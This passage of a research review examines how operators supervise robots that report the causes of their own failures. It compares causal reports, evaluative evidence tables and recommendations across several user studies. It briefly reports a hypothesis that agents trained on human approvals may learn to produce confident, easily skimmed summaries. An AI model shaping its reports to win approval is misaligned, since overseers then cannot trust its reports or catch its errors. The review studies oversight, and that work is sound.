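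Other experiments on the degree of automation had conflicting results. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman on command-and-control decisions, in which wrong advice again did the most harm when the aid recommended a specific best option. But they also describe a 2002 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, in which people using a fault-recovery aid spent more time checking diagnoses when the aid would act by itself unless they vetoed it. The veto period gave them a fixed time to check, so the higher degree of automation may not have caused the extra checking.

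### A care robot against human memory

Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should I Believe?*, tested something closer to a causal report, because their robot explained where its information came from. They showed 176 people a video in which a home healthcare robot tells a user to take medication at 4 pm, but the user remembers the time as 5 pm and questions the robot. In half of the videos, the robot restates its information. In the other half, it explains in detail, citing system records that include a schedule change made on an iPad through a family sharing account. Participants imagined being the user and decided what to do.

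Most of them, 113, chose the robot's time, while 53 chose the remembered time. Among those who chose one of the two times, 63% of people who got an explanation followed the robot, compared with 73% of people who didn't. With 83 people in each group, this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). So the study doesn't show that the explanation made people more critical, but it also provides no evidence that the explanation made them more compliant.

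The explanation did change what people thought had gone wrong.

| Most likely reason for the conflict | No explanation | With explanation | Followed the robot (both groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user made a mistake | 50% | 22% | 87% |
| The robot was at fault | 20% | 19% | 46% |
| Someone else changed the information | 5% | 35% | 34% |

People who suspected that someone else had changed the schedule followed the robot far less often than people who blamed the user's memory. The explanation may have raised a doubt that changed their decision, but participants chose a time before they gave their reasons, so some may instead have picked a reason to fit their choice.

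Wang and colleagues describe the general preference for the robot's time as a tendency toward overtrust. That goes further than their data, because they did not define either time as correct. A person who often forgets appointments might be right to believe the robot. The study measures whom people believed, not whether they could spot an error.

### Effects on the operator over time

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents (systems that carry out many steps by themselves) also makes people less able to check. They build on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more an automated system can do, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. An operator who has spent a year approving diagnoses hasn't been working them out herself, and the failures that reach her are likely to be the unusual ones.

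Mitchell and colleagues also argue that better explanations would not be enough. Reading an explanation critically takes skills that they think long use of AI agents weakens. Explanations can also be wrong, or anchor people's opinions before they have formed their own. They still think better tools are necessary, but want employers to protect operators' attention and skills as well.

Theirs is a position paper with no experiment of its own, and the support for its claims varies:

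- For overreliance and loss of skill, they cite research on AI and automation in several fields. Little of the evidence they describe comes from people overseeing agents.
- For effects on the brain, they cite initial evidence that people who wrote essays with a language model had reduced brain connectivity. Writing an essay is a different task from checking someone else's diagnosis.
- For the difficulty of staying attentive while supervising coding agents, they rely largely on developers' own accounts. They also cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.
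- They describe a further feedback loop only as a possibility. If a company trains its agents on human approvals, and tired people approve whatever reads well, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim.

Their claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" is therefore plausible but largely untested on the people it concerns. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which examines how developers review the work of software agents, notes that research on human oversight has mostly covered conventional AI. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) make the more modest claim that automation bias can erode a user's ability to control an AI system. This could happen without any lasting loss of skill, through the kind of behaviour that Skitka's students showed within a single session.

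### Errors that a report can expose

People who favour causal reports can reasonably reply that a report makes more claims than a bare instruction, which gives the operator more chances to spot an error. For example, a report might reject "slippery surface" as a cause when the operator can see a puddle under the bottle. The care robot's explanation may have worked this way, since its mention of an edited schedule gave people something specific to doubt.

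But the reply depends on the operator noticing the conflict. The pilots could feel evidence that contradicted the display, and Skitka's students had accurate gauges on the same screen, yet many of them followed the wrong advice. Some wrong reports also contain nothing that looks false. If the water is a thin film that neither the sensors nor the operator can see, "the grip was too weak" is consistent with all the visible evidence.

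An experiment could test the two predictions against each other. Operators would watch the same robot failures with no diagnosis, a one-line diagnosis or a full causal report. Most diagnoses would be right, and the first wrong one would come after a long run of right ones, because people who see errors early may stay alert. Half of the wrong reports would include a statement that the operator could see was false. The researchers would record whether operators opened the camera view or the sensor log before deciding, and how many right and wrong diagnoses they accepted.

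If causal reports help people check, operators with the full report should reject more wrong diagnoses than the other groups without rejecting more right ones. If ready diagnoses discourage checking, operators with a diagnosis should open the evidence less often than those without one, and even less often as the robot gives more right diagnoses in a row. Both could be true. The full report might help when a diagnosis contains a visibly false statement and do harm in all other cases. Its value would then depend on how often a robot's wrong diagnoses contain something an operator can see is false.

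## The view that operators need evidence they can test

A third group of researchers wants to design the report around evidence the operator can test, so that catching a wrong diagnosis doesn't depend on the report happening to contain a visible error. By this they mean evidence that would be different if the diagnosis were wrong. Some of them would leave the diagnosis out of the report.

### Evidence for and against each cause

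*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes "evaluative AI", in which a machine gives evidence for and against several hypotheses instead of recommending one. Miller compares two friends who help with hard decisions. Bluster always gives an answer and then argues for it, while Prudence asks what you have in mind and tells you what counts for and against it. In a survey during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster, though the names may have influenced their choice.

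Miller objects that contrastive explanations are one-sided because they give evidence for the machine's answer and against the alternatives, but omit evidence against the answer and for the alternatives. The causal report on the dropped bottle is one-sided in the same way, giving only support for a weak grip and only reasons to reject the other causes. The table below presents the dropped bottle in Miller's form, with a few more invented readings and a column of tests.

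| Possible cause | Evidence for | Evidence against | Test for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak grip | Grip force fell from 12 to 5 newtons, and the slip began at about 6. | The gripper held 12 newtons on its last 40 lifts. | Make the gripper squeeze a test block and watch the force. |
| Slippery surface | The camera shows a bright patch on the bottle, which may be water or glare. | The bottle held at 12 newtons, and a wet one should have slid at once. | Run a finger along the bottle. |
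| Heavy bottle | The arm rose slightly more slowly than planned. | The wrist sensor showed a load of 5 newtons, as expected. | Weigh the bottle. |

The earlier report had nowhere to list the bright patch or the gripper's good record. This one has no stated cause, confidence score or planned recovery, so the operator has to decide which cause is most likely. The robot can still shorten the list of possible causes. Miller's mock-up for diagnosing skin lesions narrows seven possible diagnoses to three, and the doctor chooses which to explore.

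Miller argues that evaluative AI suits the way people diagnose. Someone who receives a recommendation has to work out both what happened and why the machine gave that recommendation, while evaluative AI lets her concentrate on what happened. He also cites a 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists by J. W. Rudolph, which complicates the case against stating a cause. Trainees who fixed on their first idea did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about every option did little better. The best decisions came from trainees who settled on an idea early and then looked for evidence against it. A robot's diagnosis might serve as that early idea if the operator really tries to disprove it.

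To measure how strongly a fact supports a cause, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, used the "weight of evidence":

weight = log [ P(fact | this cause) / P(fact | the other causes) ]

A positive weight supports the cause and a negative one counts against it. Suppose the camera shows a bright patch in 60% of failures with wet bottles and 20% of other failures. The ratio is 3 and its natural logarithm is 1.1, so the patch is weak support for a wet surface. If only 2% of wet bottles hold at 12 newtons before they fall, compared with 60% of the others, that fact has a weight of −3.4. Together they come to −2.3, which makes a wet surface ten times less likely relative to the other causes. Then the operator touches the bottle and it feels wet, which happens with 95% of wet bottles and 1% of others. That adds 4.6 and reverses the verdict. (Adding the weights assumes that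 the facts are independent once the cause is fixed.)

### Why an accurate explanation may not help

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve joint decisions only to the extent that they help a person verify the machine's answer. Its standard is "complementary performance", where the person and the machine together do better than either would alone.

Their main example is an AI system that claims a maze has a way through and draws the path. Finding a path is slow, but following one with a finger is quick, so a person can catch a wrong path without solving the maze. The check can confirm that there is a way through but can't rule one out, because another path may exist even if the drawn one runs through a wall.

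If the maze has three exits and the question is which one is nearest, Fok and Weld predict that showing the path to the recommended exit won't help much, because the person still has to find the other two. They predict that showing the shortest paths to all three would help. This is close to Miller's argument. Evidence that fits a weak grip doesn't show that a weak grip is a better explanation than a wet surface.

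An accurate account of the machine's reasoning can fail this test. Fok and Weld describe software that classifies a film review as positive and highlights the enthusiastic phrases that led it to do so. The highlights are accurate, but the review ends by calling the film terrible, which the reader can discover only by reading the rest. A robot could likewise report accurately that the grip-force reading contributed 70% of its score for "weak grip". The operator would know why the robot chose that diagnosis but not whether the bottle was wet. An explanation that told her to touch the bottle would help her more, even if software generated it afterwards and it had no connection to how the robot reached the diagnosis.

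The word "causal" can hide this difference. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) credits causal explanations with strong verifiability, but it uses the term for explanations of how the input led to the AI's advice. These tell the operator what led to the diagnosis, when she needs to know what caused the fall.

Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 decision tasks from earlier studies. They judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in five of these tasks, and in all five, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. The same happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three, showing people the AI's answers and confidence scores was enough without explanations. This pattern fits their argument closely, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were public, so their classification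 may account for some of it.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, dispute this argument. They prove that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has the data the software used to compute it. So a causal report computed from the robot's log contains no more information than the log, though it can help a person who can't take in the whole log. The water on the operator's finger is new information, because no sensor recorded it. Guo and colleagues conclude that an explanation can be useful without verifying anything, if it prompts people to make better use of what they know. For example, a note that the robot often misjudges bottles on rainy days can't show whether it misjudged this one, but it might prompt the operator to touch the bottle.

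They also reanalysed an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, and highlighting random words raised it by 7. People can't use random highlights to verify an answer, so most of the benefit probably came from something else. This suggests that "only" is too strong if the aim is to help people decide better. It doesn't refute Fok and Weld, whose table lists the same task as one where people and AI together failed to beat the better of the two alone.

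### When checking pays

A simple rule shows when a check is worth making. It is an illustration and does not come from Miller or from Fok and Weld. Let p be the chance that the diagnosis is right, d the chance that a check catches an error, L the loss from a wrong recovery and c the cost of checking. An operator who accepts the diagnosis unchecked has an expected loss of

(1 − p) × L

If she checks, she pays c every time and suffers the loss only when the check misses an error:

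c + (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L

Checking is better when the second amount is smaller, which simplifies to

(1 − p) × d × L > c

Suppose 90% of diagnoses are right and a wrong recovery takes 20 minutes to clean up. One operator has a log of the robot's reasoning, and another can touch the bottle.

| | Reading the log | Touching the bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catching an error (d) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Cost of checking (c) | 2 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
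| Expected saving, (1 − p) × d × L | 0.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Worth checking? | No | Yes |
| Checking pays if the share of wrong diagnoses exceeds | 50% | about 3% |

The robot is equally reliable in both cases, but only the second operator should check. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be a sensible response to evidence that isn't worth reading. That explanation fits Skitka's students less well, because their gauges were easy to check.

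The rule does not account for checks that lead the operator to reject a correct diagnosis. In the earlier example of 100 reports, such rejections cut the saving from 56 retries to 26, so an unreliable check can save less than half as many retries as the rule predicts.

She also has to estimate p. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. This follows the rule if the confidence is justified. If the robot is overconfident, its confidence score will discourage worthwhile checks.

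The usual definition of appropriate reliance counts every accepted machine error as over-reliance. Fok and Weld instead ask whether the person had good reason to expect the machine to do better than she would. By their standard, an operator who skips a check that isn't worth making has relied on the robot appropriately, even if the bottle breaks.

### More hypotheses, more time

Three causes take longer to read than one. Miller accepts that evaluative AI takes more effort to use, and recommends it for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes and enough time to explore. Experiments have produced conflicting results on both the extra effort and the benefit.

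Le and colleagues asked 302 people whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. Some saw a model's answer and the evidence for it, while others saw evidence for all three prices and no recommendation. Both groups took about 18 minutes in total. The group without a recommendation agreed with fewer of the model's wrong answers (53% against 74%) but disagreed with more of its right ones (24% against 18%). Half of the model's answers were wrong, which favours the format that makes people agree less often. If the two kinds of error matter equally and people behave the same way with a better model, leaving out the recommendation leads to fewer errors only when more than about 24% of the model's answers are wrong.

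Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no gain in accuracy. His 375 participants estimated whether four strangers earned more than the median income. One group could click to see evidence for and against a higher income, and 63% of them opened both sides in every round. This group took 52 seconds per estimate, compared with 41 for people who saw only a recommendation. The evidence showed how far traits such as age had moved the model's estimate. By Fok and Weld's standard, that describes the model's reasoning but doesn't help people verify its answer. But Le and colleagues used similar evidence, so the type of evidence can't explain why the two studies disagree.

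In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. People took 48.5 seconds per decision when they explored evidence without a recommendation and 28.9 seconds when they got only a recommendation, with about the same accuracy. But recommendations led people to accept a theme on less evidence, even when they could also explore other interpretations. This is a bad sign for causal reports, which also show alternatives next to a stated cause. However, people without AI help leaned strongly towards answering "no", so the recommendations may have partly corrected a bias.

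Putting the most informative test first can save time. *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (2025) presents a system that proposes the next medical test for a patient. Three clinicians and two senior medical students judged its test choices and its updates to the patient's risk reasonable in 94.5% of 450 decisions. A robot could likewise put "run a finger along the bottle" at the top of its report.

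Designers can also make the evidence easier to reach. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, the source documents opened next to the claim, and about two-thirds of participants opened all of them. Participants judged the AI's output well whichever explanation they received. An operator watching five other robots would probably open fewer documents.

Some recoveries are too urgent for the operator to test the evidence first. Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* argues that direct advice can be critical when speed matters more than reflection. Often the robot can stop while the operator checks its diagnosis, as with a bottle on the floor. But if a load is slipping above someone's head, the operator needs an instruction immediately and can check the evidence later.

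### Novices and misleading evidence

Fok and Weld acknowledge that people can verify an answer only if they know enough about the task. A new operator can feel that a bottle is wet without knowing that the robot's usual grip can't hold a wet one. The report could state beforehand what each result would mean, for example "if your finger slides freely, more force will not help". A novice could then use the test, but would have to trust the robot's interpretation of the result. More knowledge may not remove every bias. Benk and Miller found that participants who knew more about the task were better at telling right themes from wrong ones, but knowledge had no effect on how much evidence they required. Their participants were members of the public, not professionals.

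Misleading evidence is harder to deal with because the machine selects what the operator sees. For one house in the study by Le and colleagues, all the evidence supported a medium price, and strong evidence counted against a high one. Every participant chose medium, but the correct answer was high. Removing the recommendation didn't help, because the evidence also favored the wrong answer.

Two recent proposals let people correct the evidence. The prototype in *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), designed for diagnosing skin cancer, uses blue for evidence the user has confirmed and grey for unconfirmed evidence. Users can remove an item or move it from "supporting" to "contradicting". *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes connecting facts and hypotheses in a network of supporting and attacking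 arguments, each with a numerical weight. If the operator decides the bright patch is only glare, she could lower its weight, and the software would recalculate how strongly the evidence supports each cause.

Yin and colleagues also propose ranking the hypotheses, which may bring back the original problem. Miller warned in 2023 that showing a probability for each option might fix people's attention on the most likely one, much as a recommendation does. Yin and colleagues' paper is a position paper and reports no test with users.

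Both proposals depend on the operator recognising a bad item, and neither supplies a fact that the machine failed to collect. A physical test can supply one. If the operator finds that the bottle is dry, its weight is normal and the gripper squeezes the test block properly, the cause is probably missing from the list.

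## Does knowing the cause help people choose the right recovery?

An operator who knows that the bottle is wet still has to decide what the arm should do next. How much the diagnosis helps her depends on how well she knows the remedies.

Let a be the chance that she chooses the right recovery when she has the right cause in mind, and b the chance when she doesn't. If a report raises the share of causes she gets right by g, the share of right recoveries rises by

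g × (a − b)

For example, a report might raise the share of failures that people diagnose correctly from 40% to 90%, so g = 0.5. An experienced operator with a = 0.9 and b = 0.2 then chooses the right recovery in 35 more failures out of 100, while a novice with a = 0.5 and b = 0.3 does so in only 10 more. An action recommendation could help the novice more, because she can follow it without understanding the cause. Many experiments on robot failures measure only g.

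### Explanations in a simulated kitchen

Das and colleagues tested whether people could identify both the cause of a failure and its solution. They recruited 80 people online and excluded 10 who made no mistakes even without explanations, since these were probably not novices. The other 70 watched three videos of the robot moving an object successfully, then six failures without explanations, then twelve with their group's type of explanation. The table shows what each group read when the robot could not see the target object.

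| Content | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Nothing | None |
| Failed action | "Robot could not find the object." |
| Failed action and cause | "Robot could not find the object because the object is hidden from view." |
| Failed action and history | The robot finished scanning but could not find the object. |
| Failed action, cause and history | The robot finished scanning but could not find the object, because something hid it from view. |

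People who read an explanation that included the cause were better at naming it than people who read no explanation (p = 0.001) or one that left the cause out (p = 0.014). This is as expected, because the explanation gave them the answer. The solutions are a better test because the explanation did not include them, and the results there were weaker. People who read the cause did better than people with no explanation (p = 0.007), but Das and colleagues report no significant advantage over people who read an explanation without the cause.

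Adding history, meaning the last action that had worked, seems to have done little to help people choose the right recovery. It had no significant effect in the overall test (p = 0.25). People who read the history did do better than people who got no explanation (p = 0.006), but about half of those who read the history had also read the cause.

Knowing the cause helped most when people could not see it for themselves. Some failures came from hardware or software problems that the pictures did not show. On these, the group given the fullest explanation chose better solutions than the group given no explanation (p = 0.044). On failures with visible causes, no type of explanation significantly improved the solutions. Each group had only 13 to 15 people, so none of these comparisons is very reliable.

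The task also made it easy to get from cause to solution, because each of the six causes had one solution and participants could learn the pairs by seeing their score after each answer. Real failures are often less simple. In a follow-up, *Semantic-Based Explainable AI* (2021), Das and Chernova included failures with several causes and let people select several answers. For these failures they scored recall, the share of the correct answers that a person selected. Recall doesn't penalise wrong extra answers, but on a real robot a wrong extra repair might break the bottle.

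All the scripted explanations in the 2021 kitchen study were correct. Das and colleagues also ran a study with 41 people in three groups, one of which saw explanations written by a neural network. They trained the network on kitchen failures and tested people on 12 failures in an office. Ten trained versions of the network gave exactly the right explanation 82% of the time on average. That group saw explanations from the best version, which the researchers had picked by its results on office failures, so this version may do worse in a new setting.

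People who read the generated explanations were better at naming causes than people who got no explanation (p < 0.001). They were also better at naming solutions, but that difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). Das and colleagues conclude that generated explanations work as well as scripted ones, though with 12 to 15 people per group, the study could easily have missed a real difference between the two. The results also don't separate out the cases in which an explanation was wrong, which would matter most to an operator.

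### When "because" gives no cause

An explanation can contain the word "because" and still mislead people. In *Reactive or Proactive?*, LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024) showed 186 people videos of a robot that had to put a screw into a caddy, a tray for parts. An experimenter interfered, for instance by moving the screw bin. Each participant saw three failures, each with a different type of message.

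The robot used three types of message. The least detailed was "I could not complete my task." The second named the failed step, as in "I could not pick screw because I was not able to detect screw". The third gave the actual reason, which the robot announced before attempting the step. Participants then chose the cause from a list.

| True cause | Bare message | Failed step | Actual reason |
|---|---|---|---|
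| Screw bin empty | 24% correct | 38% correct | 63% correct |
| Screw bin moved | 59% correct | 57% correct | 73% correct |
| Caddy out of reach | 33% correct | 39% correct | 81% correct |

When the bin was empty, the message that the robot could not detect a screw was true, but 52% of people who heard it wrongly concluded that the bin contained screws the robot had failed to see, compared with 5% of people who heard the bare message. A worker who believed this might adjust the camera instead of refilling the bin. Across all three failures, people were also more confident in their answers when the message named the failed step than when they heard the bare message (5.7 against 5.2 on a seven-point scale).

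The message with the actual reason also came earlier than the others, so the study can't fully separate the effects of content and timing. Participants were not asked to choose a recovery.

In *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, Robb, Liu and Hastie (2023) found a similar problem with a simulated robot that inspected a gas station. They analysed 238 sets of responses, in which people identified each failure before and after reading the robot's explanation. Explanations that included the reason, such as a low battery, made people's answers more accurate. An explanation of how the robot had set off, slowed down and stopped, with no reason given, made people more confident but no more accurate. A causal report with a long "observation" field and a vague cause could have the same effect on an operator.

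Raw data may not help novices much either. In *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024), 24 people tried to work out when and why a robot failed, using recordings of it carrying a cup to a sink. Adding plots of all the sensor readings to the video did not make them more accurate, but adding written summaries of what the robot sensed and planned made them faster and more accurate. In one failure, the robot's outstretched arm had hit a chair outside the camera's view, but most participants thought the robot couldn't find the sink. The summary mentioned the extended arm and the risk of an obstruction. These results limit the case for giving people evidence they can test, because an operator has to understand a reading before she can use it.

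### Diagnoses and recommendations compared

Banerjee and colleagues had people use what they knew to guide a robot that had to bring a cup to a couch. In one scenario, the cup was on the dining table instead of the kitchen counter, where the robot expected it. In another, a jug hid the cup. In a third, the robot was wrong about its own location, so a command to go to one place sent it to another. The last scenario combined several problems. The shortest recoveries took three to seven actions.

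Ten groups of 20 people took part. One group received no advice. The others saw three suggested diagnoses, three recommended actions, or both, and stars marked the suggestions the software was most certain of. The advice was accurate 80%, 90% or 100% of the time, depending on the group. The table gives the estimated effects compared with no advice.

| Outcome | Recommendations | Diagnoses | Both |
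|---|---|---|---|
| Resolving the failure | Large gain | No clear gain | Large gain |
| Choosing the best action | Medium gain | No clear gain | Medium gain |
| Naming a correct diagnosis | No clear gain | Small gain | Medium gain |

The large gains are quite uncertain. In the statistical model, recommendations multiplied the odds of resolving the failure by 6.6, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 29. If 70% of people could resolve a failure without recommendations, an estimated 94% could do so with them, with a plausible range of 76% to 99%.

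The gap between knowing the cause and choosing the right recovery is clearest in the group given fully accurate diagnoses. The median participant in that group named a correct diagnosis 86% of the time but chose the best action only 50% of the time. With fully accurate recommendations, the median participant chose the best action 76% of the time. A novice can know that the robot is lost, for instance, without knowing which command will get it to the kitchen counter. The AI agent in *LEAF* needed only the stated cause, without movement coordinates, to work out how to remove the lid, but people new to a robot may not be able to do the equivalent.

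This gap may be smaller than it looks. Banerjee and colleagues counted an action as best only if it lay on the shortest route to the goal, so a sensible look around the room could be marked as a mistake. Most participants dealt with a robot no more than three times a year, and the researchers note that experts might make better use of a diagnosis.

The result is also hard to apply to autonomous recovery, because a robot that already knows the best action can carry it out without asking anyone. The operator is there for the cases in which the robot has chosen wrongly, and a high success rate with perfect recommendations does not measure how well people handle those cases.

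### Can a diagnosis soften a wrong recommendation?

Banerjee and colleagues recommend showing operators both a diagnosis and a suggested action, partly because they think the diagnosis limits the harm when the suggestion is wrong. For example, an operator who reads "the bottle is wet" next to "grip harder" has a reason to hesitate. This is plausible, but their experiment could not test it properly.

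When participants saw both kinds of advice, the diagnosis and the recommended action were wrong at the same steps, so no one saw a wrong recommendation next to a correct diagnosis. Diagnoses could therefore have helped people catch wrong recommendations only indirectly, through what they had learned from correct diagnoses at other steps. The wrong suggestions were also random, so a wrong diagnosis and a wrong action might not fit together. A real robot usually derives its recovery from its diagnosis, so its errors are more likely to agree with each other and harder to spot.

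Their statistical model could not detect the effect either. In outline, and leaving out the scenario and the participants' backgrounds, it was

log-odds of success = baseline + effect of advice type + effect of accuracy

This assumes that a drop in accuracy changes the log-odds by the same amount whatever type of advice people receive. If diagnoses soften the harm, the drop should be smaller for people who see both kinds of advice than for people who see only recommendations. Testing that requires an interaction term between advice type and accuracy, which the researchers left out because they could not have estimated it reliably. They based their suggestion on the plotted results, where the groups with both kinds of advice seemed to avoid the drop.

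The drop is puzzling because people did worse with diagnoses that were 90% accurate than with ones that were 80% accurate. The 90% group had the lowest success rate, 12 people out of 20. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the drop to overtrust, reasoning that people relax when advice is nearly always right.

But the 80% and 90% groups received equally accurate advice for their first four actions, with a wrong suggestion only at the second. The 80% groups got their next wrong suggestion at the fifth. Someone who finished in four actions, which was possible in three of the four scenarios, therefore got one wrong suggestion in four under either label. Overtrust could still explain the drop if the error at the fifth action made the 80% groups more wary of the advice. Chance could also explain it, because the effect was small.

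### Adding a cause to a request for help

A robot that needs help can also tell people what to do, with or without explaining the cause of the failure. Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration*, using a real robot and 55 people who had never worked physically with one. Participants worked with the robot to put household objects on a shelf over four rounds. The robot failed at planned points and asked aloud for help.

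Every spoken explanation included a request, so the study shows what a cause adds to a recommendation. For a heavy object, the shortest version was "I can't carry the object" followed by "Carry it for me". The medium version added that the object was too heavy for the robot's arm. The fullest version also mentioned the step that had worked and made the request more specific.

In the first round, 9 of 11 people handled the heavy object correctly after the shortest version, 6 of 11 after the medium version and 32 of 33 after the fullest. The medium group was also the slowest. So adding only the cause didn't help, though the difference between nine people and six could easily be due to chance.

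The cause may have mattered more when the robot couldn't reach the right part of the shelf. After hearing "Place it for me", only 2 of 11 people put the object in the right place. Khanna and colleagues think people understood the failure but used the upper shelf because they didn't know the robot meant the lower one. The fullest version asked people to use the part of the shelf the robot couldn't reach, and 20 of the 33 who heard it succeeded.

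The same pattern appeared in the last two rounds. Among people who heard the same version throughout, 2 of 11 succeeded in each round with the shortest version, 4 or 5 of 11 with the medium version and 8 of 11 with the fullest. Knowing that the destination was out of reach probably helped a few people work out which shelf to use, but naming the place in the request seems to have worked better.

These results suggest that a cause is most useful when it supplies information missing from the recommendation. If "hold the bottle by the neck" is already clear, adding "because it is wet" does little for someone who only has to follow the instruction. An operator who has to decide whether the instruction is right needs the reason, but Khanna and colleagues didn't test this because they never gave participants a bad request to reject.

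### Approval, awareness and control

Lee, Praveena and Mutlu (2024), in *REX*, studied people's opinions of recoveries that a robot had already carried out. They had 162 people each judge four versions of a story in which a household robot couldn't do what its user wanted and did something else instead. For example, the robot put the groceries on the kitchen table because someone was painting the counter.

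| Version | Robot's action judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| No repair, no explanation | 25% |
| Repair, with the type of conflict | 48% |
| Repair, with the reason for the conflict | 68% |
| Repair, with the reasons for the conflict and for the repair | 77% |

Trust and satisfaction also rose when the explanation included reasons. The robot made a repair in each of the last three versions, so the fuller explanations probably account for most of the rise from 48% to 77%. This could be good, because some of the repairs made little sense without the reason. But a good explanation could also make people approve of a recovery they should stop. The study can't distinguish these possibilities, because it measured opinions and didn't test whether people could catch wrong diagnoses.

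People did object to some well-explained repairs. In one story, the robot couldn't walk the dogs, so it opened the back door to let them out. Participants called this inappropriate in 65% of the answers, and worried about burglars and runaway dogs. A clear idea of what the robot had done was enough for them to see these risks without a diagnosis. In a later study, 24 people dealt with a physical robot. Five of the eight who considered safety risks didn't want it to attempt repairs by itself.

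An explanation can also help people predict a robot without making them feel more in control of it. In Zhang's (2022) master's thesis at Delft, *Using explanations to improve subjective experience of control*, 34 people supervised a simulated rescue robot. They set its priorities and watched it choose whom to rescue. For half of them, the robot explained its next choice and named different priorities that would have changed it.

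People who received explanations scored 40% on questions about what would happen next, compared with 26% for those who did not (p = 0.04). Both groups felt about equally in control (3.10 out of 5 with explanations, 3.12 without). One participant complained of being unable to override the robot's choice. A causal report that arrives after the veto window has closed may similarly leave the operator well informed but unable to act.

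Operator studies from 2026 have mostly examined other parts of the problem:

- In *RFM-HRI* (2026), 64% of people preferred a robot to explain itself in words after a failure. Their preferences did not differ significantly between types of failure, which says nothing about whether they would choose different recoveries.
- In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), participants tended to find a failure less severe if the robot noticed it at once and began to correct it.
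- *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) tested how to divide failures between a remote and an on-site operator, with 20 participants.
- *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) examined how well operators' instructions freed a stuck robot. It compared people with different levels of expertise, not reports with different content.
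- In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot named the part of a task it was unsure about and asked people to demonstrate the right behaviour. The study measured how useful the demonstrations were, but the robot always named the right part.

### Separating the cause from the recommendation

Knowing the correct cause helps novices most with naming what went wrong, especially when they can't see it. It also helps them choose a recovery if each cause has one obvious remedy. When the remedy takes several steps or depends on the situation, a clear, correct recommendation helps more. There is hardly any evidence on trained operators, who might gain much more from a diagnosis because they already know the remedies.

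To measure the two kinds of advice separately, researchers would have to make each right or wrong independently of the other. They would also need failures in which the cause alone doesn't determine the right recovery. For example, the arm should wipe a wet bottle if a cloth is within reach and otherwise hold it by the neck. Telling people that the bottle is wet then gives them useful information without also recommending a recovery.

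| Comparison | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Right diagnosis against no advice | The value of knowing the cause |
| Right recommendation against no advice | The value of being told what to do |
| Wrong recommendation with a right diagnosis, against the same recommendation alone | Whether the cause helps people reject bad advice |
| Wrong recommendation with a matching wrong diagnosis, against the same recommendation alone | Whether a consistent false account makes bad advice more convincing |

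The researchers should record each person's choice before showing the result, because people who see the outcome can find the answer by trial and error. At the end of the study, they should include some failures with no advice. People who have learned to connect causes with remedies should do better on these than people who have only followed instructions.

Such an experiment would need more participants than most existing ones. If each person makes one decision, a study needs about 80 people per group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct choices from 60% to 80%. With 20 per group, the rise would have to be from 60% to about 94% to have the same chance of being detected. Half of the participants should have worked with the robot before. If the formula at the start is right, these participants should gain more from the diagnosis than novices, and they may be the only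 ones who can use it to reject a bad recommendation.

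## Do people notice when the diagnosis is wrong?

Hardly any robot experiments have measured how often operators notice that a diagnosis is wrong. The closest evidence comes from a study on a simulated spacecraft, where trained people worked with a software agent that diagnosed several faults correctly in a row and then got one wrong.

### A life-support system with a repair agent

AutoCAMS is a computer simulation of the equipment that keeps the air in a space capsule breathable. Its five subsystems control oxygen, nitrogen (and with it cabin pressure), carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity, and they run automatically until something breaks. In the version Manzey and colleagues used, nine faults could occur in the oxygen or nitrogen supply, including blocked valves, leaking valves and defective sensors.

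When a fault occurs, a red light comes on and a clock starts. The operator has to identify the cause and order the matching repair from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, and in the meantime she controls the affected subsystem by hand. If the repair is wrong, the light stays red and she has to keep controlling the subsystem by hand until she finds the right one.

The Automated Fault Identification and Recovery Agent, or AFIRA, helps with this. Manzey and colleagues compared three versions.

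| Version | What AFIRA does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | Names the fault | Plans the response and carries it out |
| Diagnosis and plan | Names the fault and lists the actions to take | Carries out the actions |
| Full recovery | Names the fault, lists the actions and carries them out | Confirms the diagnosis and the plan first |

The full-recovery version closely resembles a robot that waits for approval before it acts.

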